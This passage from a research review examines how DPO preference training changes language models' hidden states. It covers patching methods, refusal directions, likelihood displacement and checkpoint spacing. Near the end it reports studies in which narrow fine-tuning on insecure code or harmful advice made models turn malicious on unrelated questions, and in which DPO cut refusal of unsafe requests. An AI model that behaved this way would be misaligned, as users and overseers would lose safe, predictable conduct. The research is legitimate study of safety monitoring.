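| 12 to 32 | 0 | 5% of the incoming difference | Rises to 2.93v |

The two checkpoints' representations differ at 23 of the 32 layers, and the difference is largest at the last layer. About two thirds of that final difference comes from blocks that training did not change. The weight term is non-zero only at block 10.

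*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) uses a similar split to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. It compares the old and new blocks on the new input, so its weight term is f′(h′) − f(h′). Suppose a block multiplies its input by 0.1 before training and by 0.2 afterwards, and changes in earlier blocks raise that input from 10 to 12. The block's output rises by 1.4, from 1 to 2.4. If the weight term is computed on the old input, it is 1.0 and the input term is 0.4. If it is computed on the new input, the weight term is 1.2 and the input term is 0.2.

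The choice matters most when altered blocks depend on each other. If training changes block 20 so that it responds only to the vector that block 10 now produces, block 20's weight term is zero on the old input and non-zero on the new one. Anyone using the split to look for altered blocks should therefore calculate both versions.

Nuti and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the final difference. This limit shrinks to zero as the weight terms become small relative to the old blocks' output, but it includes a factor (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of blocks and K is the most that an old block can amplify a change in its input. With K = 1 and 32 blocks, this factor is about 4.3 billion, so small weight terms do not guarantee a small final difference in practice.

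The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contained several examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the relative difference between the pretrained and chat models' final hidden states at first fell, while the weight terms' share of the total rose.

### What patching carries over

The split also clarifies what researchers can learn from activation patching. Each row of the table describes something they might copy from the later checkpoint into a run of the earlier one.

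| Copied at block ℓ | Difference introduced at that point |
|---|---|
| All hidden states after the block | Everything that blocks 1 to ℓ have contributed |
| The block's output | Weight term plus input term |
| The block's weights | Weight term on the old input |

Patching a whole layer, as in the first row, carries over every change from earlier in the network. In the example with block 10, copying the hidden states after any layer from 10 to 32 reproduces the new model's output exactly. The first layer where the patch works identifies the altered block, but the 22 layers after it give an equally strong effect.

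Patching a single component has a similar problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a component's copied output already reflects the source run's version of every earlier layer. Copying the output of block 15 would therefore change the model's behaviour even though block 15 has its original weights.

If the patch covers only one token, its effect also depends on whether attention has already moved the relevant information to that token and whether the remaining blocks can still use it. A peak in the effect then shows where the information is available and usable, not where training changed the model. Chaudhury's middle-layer peak can be interpreted this way. Patching the answer token at the last layer nearly copies the other run's answer, so *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves out the final block.

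*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows how much the result of patching depends on what is copied. It reports patches between different prompts within each of nine Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Copying the residual stream recovered half of the effect at about 65 to 70 per cent of the model's depth and all of it by 80 per cent of the depth. Copying only the MLP outputs recovered less than 40 per cent of the effect at any layer, with no sharp peak. The residual-stream curve alone could therefore make a gradual accumulation look like a switch at one depth.

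In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying outputs identifies the same parts of a model as copying weights. They used pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models, and their main example was an instruction to answer in capital letters. For each attention head and MLP neuron, they measured how far each kind of copy moved the base model's hidden state towards a direction associated with the instruction.

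In Llama 3.2 3B, copying outputs picked out mainly heads and neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out mainly neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top-ranked middle-layer heads sharply reduced the model's success, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons had a strong effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons supply the signal and middle-layer heads gather and route it. The models they compared differ by all of Meta's post-training, and they kept only six tasks because the others gave directions too weak to use. Behaviours that no single direction describes may work differently. Still, the result is direct evidence that patching can peak at layers well after those whose weights supply the change.

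Researchers can also switch weights token by token, as Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) did in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They used SFT to teach four models new facts about films, then ran each pretrained model with the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens only. Using those weights at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt nearly matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none of that accuracy. Patching the residual stream at the last token could not have separated the contributions of the two positions, because the hidden state there already contains whatever attention has brought from the name.

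Two models can give similar patching results even if training changed the hidden states. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3's SFT model. Within each model, they copied hidden states from a true statement into a matching false one and mapped how much each layer and token moved the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". The base model's maps correlated with those of the trained models at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. However, Du and colleagues had set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and a few of the remaining values differed between models by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

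They also patched hidden states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the trained models, but states from the trained models often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and, at the same layers and tokens, added some that the base model could not use. Neither trained model isolates the effect of preference optimisation, and the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model.

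### Testing depth

To test whether a change is local in depth, we can calculate the weight term for every block and find how much of the total squared length falls in the few largest terms. This needs a control because some blocks respond more strongly than others to any change in their weights. One control is to repeat the calculation with random noise that has the same total size as the real update but is spread evenly over all the blocks. This shows how the squared length is distributed across blocks when the change is not local.

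A large weight term may not affect behaviour, so the next step is to copy the new weights of the chosen blocks into the earlier checkpoint and see whether the new behaviour appears. The reverse test puts the old weights back into those blocks of the later checkpoint. Equally large sets of other blocks serve as the control. SPINAL's gradient share for the last ten layers shows where training acted on the weights, but not whether the changes there were enough to alter behaviour.

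Heimersheim and Nanda explain why researchers should patch in both directions. If a behaviour requires changes in both block 10 and block 20, copying only one block's new weights into the old model does not produce the behaviour, but restoring only one block's old weights in the new model removes it. If either change is enough on its own, copying one block into the old model produces the behaviour, but restoring one block in the new model has no effect. Testing in only one direction would miss the relevant blocks in one of these two cases.

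### Testing direction

For direction, we can take the difference H′ − H at a middle layer, without subtracting its mean, and find its singular values s_i. The top k directions hold the following share of the squared drift:

$$\mathrm{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

A set of 100 prompts gives at most 100 non-zero singular values, so the top ten directions hold at least 10 per cent of the squared drift regardless of the effect of training. Finding the directions on one set of prompts and measuring their share of the squared drift on another avoids this problem.

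Even if a few directions hold most of the drift, behaviour may depend on the rest. To check, we can remove the change along those directions and leave the rest in place:

$$\tilde{h} = h' - P(h' - h)$$

where P projects onto the top k directions. If the model then behaves as it did before training, the new behaviour needed those directions. Adding P(h′ − h) to the earlier checkpoint tests whether they are enough on their own. If DPO acts as a single steering vector, as Raina and colleagues argue, both tests should succeed with k = 1.

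The usual control, restoring the old values along random directions, is too easy to beat. Ten random directions in a space of 4,096 hold on average 0.24 per cent of the squared difference, so restoring the values along them would barely change the hidden state. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part removed in the real test. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* uses a similar control for learned prefixes, which are vectors placed before a prompt to change the model's answer. The learned prefixes moved the answer much further than random prefixes of the same norm.

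Matching the size may still not be enough, because later layers may barely respond to a random direction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used more realistic control directions in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They fine-tuned models on a single subject, such as false facts about baking, and averaged the resulting change in hidden states on unrelated web text. They then replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along this average with the base model's component. For the control, they took 64 differences between the base model's hidden states at two random tokens from conversations, which should lie in directions that the model uses.

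Replacing the component along the average difference clearly raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models. On web text it lowered the loss in two of them, which suggests that the shared shift was a form of overfitting. The control directions mostly had effects close to zero, except in Gemma 3 1B, whose hidden states had changed so much that replacing the component along almost any direction did some harm.

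This control matches the kind of direction but not the size of the change. The two models differ a lot along their average difference and probably much less along a control direction, so the control makes a smaller change. Scaling each control vector to the length of the part removed would also match the size.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction can also pass the removal test for the wrong reason. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and only the second affects later layers. If the new model's hidden state is (2, 0) and the old model's is (0, 0), the difference has no effect on the output. But copying the new value into the old state along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1), which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer zero. The direction therefore seems to matter, although the second coordinate is zero in both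 models on this input. Checking whether a patch moves any direction outside the range seen in either model can help catch this error.

Whether a direction changes may also depend on the property it represents. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements stayed much the same after post-training. Probes trained on the base model were within 4 percentage points of those trained on the SFT or Instruct model itself. The refusal direction changed more. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse 100 per cent of harmless prompts, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. The direction from Tülu 3's SFT model produced 98 per cent refusal in the Instruct model, although the two models were post-trained separately. The base direction still transferred fairly well to the SFT model, where it produced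 85 per cent refusal.

### Testing units

To test whether a few units account for a change, researchers can copy those units' activations from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and then do the reverse. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a version for generated text, in which the SFT or base model writes the answer and at each step receives the chosen neurons' activations from the DPO model on the same text so far. Random sets of neurons, matched in size and from the same layers, provide a control.

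Because activations also reflect earlier changes, this test finds units that carry the change, but training may not have altered those units' own weights. Finding units whose weights did change requires copying weights, which is slow for individual neurons. Sun and colleagues needed about 25 hours to test every neuron in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 days for Llama 2 13B. A gradient-based approximation took less than half a minute, but its overlap with the exact method's top 1,000 neurons was 80 per cent in the smaller model and 49 per cent in the larger one.

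Ablation can make an important unit look minor if other units compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Ablating the backups at the same time would reveal more of the original unit's effect.

The result also depends on how many units the test includes. In Mistral 7B, the 256 toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues patched accounted for 16.5 per cent of DPO's effect. When they selected only neurons that directly promoted toxic words, 14 remained, and these accounted for 0.6 per cent. Plotting the effect against the number of units, for both the selected units and random sets, would show how quickly the effect accumulates.

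Single units may be less informative in larger models. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) measured the effect of intervening on one attention head at a time in four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model of the same generation. In every pair, the largest single-head effect was weaker in the larger model. This could mean that larger models spread the same work over more heads, but Frank cautions that the result depends on how the method selects heads and which direction it changes. The study also compared finished models rather than checkpoints, so it does not show that preference optimisation becomes less local with scale. The result is still a reason to test groups of heads as well as individual ones.

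### Testing inputs

A change that is local in inputs should produce much more drift on prompts like those in the preference data than on neutral text. Nuti and colleagues similarly compared conversations from a preference dataset with web text, using the weight terms' share of the total at the last token. In eight of nine chat models, a random conversation had a higher share than a random web excerpt at least 89 per cent of the time. For the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, the figure was 63 per cent. They used pretrained models as the baseline, so the difference may come from any later training stage.

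Conversations also differ from web text in format, which could account for some of the gap. The best control is a set of neutral questions of similar length in the same chat template. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) provides evidence that the template matters. As a model processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token, which attention uses to pass information to later tokens. Loos and Eberle used LoRA to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. They then had the base models answer using the keys and values that the fine-tuned models had stored for the prompt.

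The base models picked up habits such as answering in German, but mostly did not gain skills such as extracting records from text. For several habits, much of the shift in predictions came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example, so drift at such tokens could be large even when the question is neutral. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the trained models depended less on the stored vectors, so LoRA may exaggerate the pattern. The experiments trained narrow behaviours rather than preferences between answers.

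Narrow training can also leave a clear trace on text unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models built on seven others, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the change in hidden states over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts and looked for words associated with that average. Adding the average to a fine-tuned model's hidden states made the model write text like its training data. A language model that saw these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

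Chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no readable trace. This does not mean that it changed hidden states only on conversations, because shifts that differ from text to text cancel out in an average. If δ_i is the change on text i and δ̄ is the average change, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i - \bar\delta\|^2$$

Minder and colleagues interpret δ̄, which contributes only the first term on the right. A test on neutral text should report both terms, because a broad change could appear almost entirely in the second term.

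Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces that Minder and colleagues found. This fits the earlier suggestion that narrow training data make a single shared shift more likely, although Minder and colleagues did not test DPO.

### Results that would settle the question for one run

To settle the question for one run, researchers would need an SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint trained from it, held-out preference pairs and matched neutral prompts. They should choose their measure of behaviour before they start, because Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted can change which components appear important. One suitable choice would be the preference margin together with the rate of the target behaviour in generated answers.

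| Sense | Result that would support local change | Result that would support broad change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | New weights in a few blocks produce the behaviour, and restoring the old ones removes it | The effect builds up gradually as more blocks receive new weights, in whatever order |
| Direction | A few directions, found on other prompts, are both necessary and sufficient | The behaviour fades only after the removal of many directions |
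| Units | A small set has far more effect than random sets of equal size | Only sets that include a large share of the units have much effect |
| Inputs | Drift and behaviour change on preference prompts but hardly at all on neutral ones | Both change by similar amounts on the two sets |

Researchers would also have to define "a few" in advance. They might count a change as local in depth if three of 32 blocks produce at least 80 per cent of the gain in preference margin and restoring the old weights in those blocks removes at least 80 per cent of it. Some runs would fit neither the local nor the broad description. For example, if the early and late blocks can each produce the behaviour alone, restoring the old weights in either group would leave it in place.

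The four tests may give different answers, and none of the studies discussed here applied all of them to the same preference-optimisation run. The tests do not require intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could try them on the SFT and DPO models already available for Tülu 3 8B.

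## When the change happens, and whether it comes before a change in behaviour

Comparing the checkpoints from before and after preference optimisation can show where hidden states changed, but not when. The timing matters because hidden states can give early warning of a change in behaviour only if they change first.

The final hidden state and the output matrix together determine the model's output probabilities, so the hidden state can change before behaviour does only if we measure behaviour more coarsely than probability. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token and can open its reply with either a refusal or an answer. Training raises the probability of refusal from 5 to 45 per cent, and the model still answers every time. A little more training raises it to 55 per cent, and the model refuses every time. The hidden states and the probability of refusal both changed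 long before the refusal rate did, and the probability is easier to record than the hidden states. A hidden-state monitor therefore has to give better warning than output probabilities, not just better warning than the refusal rate.

### An early burst in four small models

The most closely spaced hidden-state readings come from Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They used rank-8 LoRA to train three base models (TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B and Mistral 7B) and the already instruction-tuned Phi-3-mini 3.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained each model separately on the helpful part, the harmless part and a mixture of the two. The main runs lasted 300 or 400 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 or 100. Further runs had a checkpoint every 5 steps up to step 50.

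The abstract describes the training as supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, and an appendix confirms that the models learned to imitate the chosen answers. The rejected answers in the dataset were not used, so the loss never trained the models against a particular answer. Readers could easily miss this because the word "alignment" appears next to the name of a preference dataset, but the results may not carry over to preference optimisation.

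At each checkpoint, Malhotra and colleagues ran the same 750 prompts (250 helpful, 250 harmful and 250 benign) and recorded the last token's hidden state at five layers. This gave a cloud of 250 points for each layer and kind of prompt. They described each cloud's shape with persistent homology, which links points at increasing distances and tracks the resulting pieces and loops. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate pieces below a distance of 1. At 1, links along the sides form a loop, and at 1.41, links across the diagonals fill it in. Persistent homology records the loop as a bar from 1 to 1.41, and all the bars of a cloud make up its barcode.

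The speed of change is the distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints. The calculation pairs the bars to minimise their total movement and shrinks any unpaired bar to nothing. If training stretched the square's sides to 1.1, the bar would run from 1.1 to 1.56, and the distance would be √(0.1² + 0.14²), or about 0.17.

Barcodes, like CKA, are unaffected by any shift shared by all prompts. They would therefore not detect most of DPO's effect if DPO mainly adds the same vector to every hidden state, as Raina and colleagues argue.

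In the closely spaced runs, the speed rose, peaked and fell within 50 steps. To test whether change was concentrated early, Malhotra and colleagues computed the share of all movement that occurred in the first third of the checkpoints, then shuffled the checkpoints and computed it again. The real share was significantly higher than expected from shuffling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma on the helpful data (p = 0.12).

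In the three models for which the researchers repeated the training runs, the curves were nearly the same across three random seeds. The curves were also nearly the same for all three kinds of training data, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically during the burst. The burst therefore shows that fine-tuning has begun but gives little information about which behaviour the model is learning.

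Shuffling also doesn't rule out some ordinary explanations. A learning rate that warms up and then decays would by itself make the speed rise and fall. LoRA could do the same, because what it adds to the weights normally starts at zero. Running the same schedule on unrelated text would show how much of the burst comes from the training procedure.

Simpler measures, including the movement of the average hidden state, also detected the burst. In Gemma, that movement fell back to its baseline by about step 35, while the barcode speed stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues interpret the difference as continuing reorganisation. But they also found about 238 loops in a purely random cloud of the same size, so small movements in accidental loops may explain some of the difference. Effective rank rose steadily through DPO in Li and colleagues' re-run of Tülu 3's recipe, so not every measure peaks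 early.

### Whether hidden states moved before the output

Malhotra and colleagues also measured how fast the output changed. They compared the next-token probabilities of consecutive checkpoints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions. For three of the models, they report the step at which each speed peaked.

| Model | Training data | Hidden-state speed peaks | Output speed peaks |
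|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Helpful | Step 15 | Step 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Harmless | Step 20 | Step 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Mixed | Step 20 | Step 20 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Helpful | Step 10 | Step 15 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Harmless | Step 5 | Step 10 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | Mixed | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpful | Step 5 | Step 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmless | Step 10 | Step 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | Step 5 | Step 10 |

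Hidden states changed fastest one checkpoint before the output did in five runs, and at the same checkpoint in four. They never peaked later, but in four runs they peaked at step 5, the first reading, so the output could not have peaked at an earlier one. Because each reading covers five steps, a lead of one checkpoint could mean that the peaks were almost simultaneous or almost ten steps apart, and the output could have peaked slightly earlier in runs that appear tied. Speed also peaks after a change begins. An alarm would depend on when each measure first left its ordinary range, which the table does not show.

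Refusal is the most important behaviour here for safety monitoring. In the three base models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 2 to 3 per cent throughout. In Phi-3 it rose to between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the training data. The test used only 60 prompts, so 2 to 3 per cent is one or two refusals, and a small change would have been hard to see. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that hidden states can reorganise without a visible change in behaviour. This is a drawback for early warning, because an alarm based on the burst would have wrongly signalled a change in refusal in three of the four models.

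A real lead can arise if the model represents an answer before its output matrix can express it. *Learning to Read Out*, a 2026 study of pretraining, reports such a lag, which is largest early on. In the Pythia models, the output matrix changed most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining, long before preference optimisation starts. This lag cannot explain the leads in the table, because LoRA trained only the attention matrices and left the output matrix frozen.

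### The falling likelihood of chosen answers

Most of what researchers know about the course of DPO comes from output probabilities. As the worked example of the DPO loss showed, the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement when it happens on average across the training pairs. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

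This can happen, for example, if the output vectors differ in only one coordinate, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training pushes the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is −1 in that coordinate. Moving the hidden state two units that way changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −4 and +2. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 then become 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8.5 to 63, which lowers the loss, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

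For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the final-layer hidden states, called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{w},\; \sum_k h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

Here h_k^w is the hidden state from which the model predicts token k of the chosen answer, h_k^l is the same for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. If the chosen sum is (3, 0) and the rejected sum is (4, 0), the score is 12 − 9 = 3. If the rejected sum is (0, 4) instead, the score is 0 − 9 = −9.

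Computing the score takes one pass through the data before training starts. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked preference pairs by score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each set. The chosen answers' log-probability fell further on sets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring sets. Neither the edit distance between the two answers in a pair nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the fall.

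They then used DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models wrote their own candidate answers, and for over 70 per cent of prompts both candidates were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. They divided out the effect of length on these scores, because a longer rejected answer tends to raise them.

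This is the clearest case here of hidden states predicting a change in behaviour. But CHES describes how one model represents one dataset, not how the hidden states change between checkpoints. Computing it before a run and watching the high-scoring pairs during training is a precaution that takes little compute.

Later studies followed the fall over time. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and found that the chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. Their analysis of a single training step explains the reversal. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. For a small step with learning rate η, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

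$$\eta\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

where z is β times the gap between the log-ratios. The terms before the last bracket are positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. It has the same form as CHES with the sign reversed, and gradients in place of hidden states. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 1.5, and the chosen answer becomes less likely. The bracket can be negative only if g_l is longer than g_w. That may become more common during training, because a less likely answer tends to have a longer gradient. In Jian and colleagues' run, the measured bracket started positive and turned negative.

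*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a vision-language model, where the chosen answers' reward (β times their log-ratio) declined after about step 1,000. The reward ended near +2, above its starting value of 0, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the decline.

A fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers may be an early sign that the model's own answers will get worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA to summarise Reddit posts and saved a checkpoint after each of four passes through the data (epochs). After the first epoch, the chosen answers were less likely on average, but the model still won 51.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Its win rate dropped to 45.0 per cent after two epochs and 34.7 per cent after four. Of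 the chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent became less likely again in every later epoch.

In that run, a simple output measure moved at least one checkpoint before quality dropped. It isn't a reliable warning sign, though, since Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves models despite the displacement. An output measure can also stay steady during a large change. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes DPO with an added SFT term that keeps chosen answers likely. The reward for chosen answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the reward for rejected answers fell to −14.2.

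### Where the probability goes

If chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the gains go largely to whatever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the score of each other token in proportion to how likely that other token already was.

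Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1. The scores change by +0.90, +0.09, +0.009 and −0.999, and the new probabilities are 0.954, 0.042, 0.004 and 0.0002. The second token loses more than half of its probability, although training did not target it. The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of the first token's gain came from the second and third tokens.

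Ren and Sutherland tested this on six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 training prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. Over eight epochs of DPO, all the answers they tracked became less likely. They also summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer. That total rose from −113 to −63, so the predictions became much more concentrated.

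Training on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT made the rejected ones more likely, which weakened the effect. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat the usual one in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives figures for Pythia 410M that fit this account. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen answers by 11.90 and of rejected answers by 26.35, but raised that of the most likely response by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in vision-language models to rejected answers that the model can already reject easily. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead argues that steps against the rejected answer grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics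 of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to GRPO, where the training answers change at every iteration.

Researchers still disagree about why the likelihood falls. The proposed explanations listed in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) include similarity between answers, the starting SFT model, limited model capacity and interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments show that the likelihood can fall without such interference, though interference may make the fall worse. Lowering the likelihood of rejected answers may also help DPO generalise to new prompts better than SFT does, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which separates this part of DPO from the part that raises the likelihood of chosen answers.

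These studies tracked probabilities but not hidden states, so they don't show which changes first during DPO. The squeezing effect suggests checking whether final hidden states move towards the output vectors of tokens that were already likely.

### Harmfulness directions across Olmo 3

Maruyama and Pace's 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B cover a much longer period. They computed a general direction from harmless to harmful prompts and one for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation. The directions fell into three groups, one from early and middle pretraining, one from late pretraining and one from post-training, and were more similar within groups than between them. The directions for all seven kinds of harm changed in nearly the same way, and the average hidden state for harmless prompts jumped at the same checkpoints. This suggests that the whole representation changed,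 not only the model's handling of harm.

Only three of the 39 checkpoints come from post-training, each from the end of a stage. The large turn between the base model and the SFT checkpoint could have happened in the first few steps of SFT or gradually throughout it. The small difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints doesn't rule out a larger movement during DPO that later steps reversed. Maruyama and Pace also warn that, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, some neighbouring ones can look further apart than others.

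The harmfulness directions from their probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even near the start of pretraining, before the model could have learned what harm is. Differences in wording between the two sets of prompts were enough to separate them. On test sets that matched the prompts' wording and structure more closely, the untrained model performed near chance. Someone using only the first test might wrongly conclude that the model represented harm long before it could act on that knowledge.

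A readable direction does not necessarily affect behaviour. When Maruyama and Pace added directions from different checkpoints to the final model's hidden states, the earliest ones could not reliably control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards had modest effects, and those from post-training had much stronger ones. The study did not track each checkpoint's own refusal rate, so it cannot show whether the direction changed before refusal did.

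### Changes that come late

Some unwanted behaviour appears well after the early burst. The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, which can make models behave badly on unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which used checkpoints every 5 steps of a 40-step run, models had on average learned 93 per cent of the coding task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint avoided the problem and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance.

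The date of the change also depends on which behaviour is measured. *Emergent Misalignment* scored Qwen2.5 7B Instruct at every checkpoint and found that medical fine-tuning made the model invent facts before it became malicious. Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, address this by combining a statistical measure of overall change in the output with a language model's scores for specific traits described in plain English.

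Internal signs of a sudden change have proved unreliable for telling when behaviour changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. They saved the LoRA adapter every 5 steps and looked for sharp turns in its path. They found one near step 200 of the first phase and none in the later two. Across training, such turns did not consistently match misaligned behaviour. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

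### How often to save checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a brief peak. Suppose the hidden states in two runs move steadily in one direction, by the following distances.

| Steps | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 to 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 20 to 30 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 to 40 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 to 50 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 to 100 | 10 | 10 |

With checkpoints at steps 0, 50 and 100, both runs show a change of 40 followed by 10. The peak in run A is visible only with more closely spaced checkpoints. If the hidden states had moved away and then returned by step 50, comparing the first two checkpoints would have shown no change. All the peaks Malhotra and colleagues list fall between steps 5 and 20, before the second checkpoint of their main runs.

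The right checkpoint spacing depends on how long a change lasts, which nobody knows in advance for a new DPO run. A reasonable starting assumption is that a change's duration is proportional to the step at which it occurs. For example, a run with a learning rate ten times lower may take about ten times as many steps to reach the same stage and to pass through it. If a change around step t lasts 0.3t steps and we want about three checkpoints within it, they should be about 0.1t steps apart.

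Near the start, this rule would call for gaps of less than one step, so we need a minimum, such as 2 steps. Late in a long run, it would leave gaps wide enough to miss a sudden decline, so we also need a maximum, such as 50 steps. The gap after step t is then

$$g(t) = \min\big(\max(2,\; 0.1t),\; 50\big)$$

For a run of 2,000 steps, this gives the following schedule, in addition to the starting model.

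| Steps | Gap between checkpoints | Number saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 2 steps | 10 |
| 20 to 500 | 10 per cent of the current step | About 34 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 50 steps | 30 |

The total is about 74 checkpoints. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 27 steps apart, and the first would come after every peak in Malhotra and colleagues' table. The constants are only a starting point. A short pilot run with the intended learning rate and batch size would show whether the dense period is long enough, although a different β may change the model's training trajectory.

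Unevenly spaced checkpoints can also create a false early peak. If hidden states jitter at random from step to step, the distance between two checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. Dividing by the number of steps makes the apparent speed five times higher over a 2-step gap than over a 50-step gap. To avoid this, we can take a second reading 2 steps after each later checkpoint and compare speeds only over 2-step gaps.

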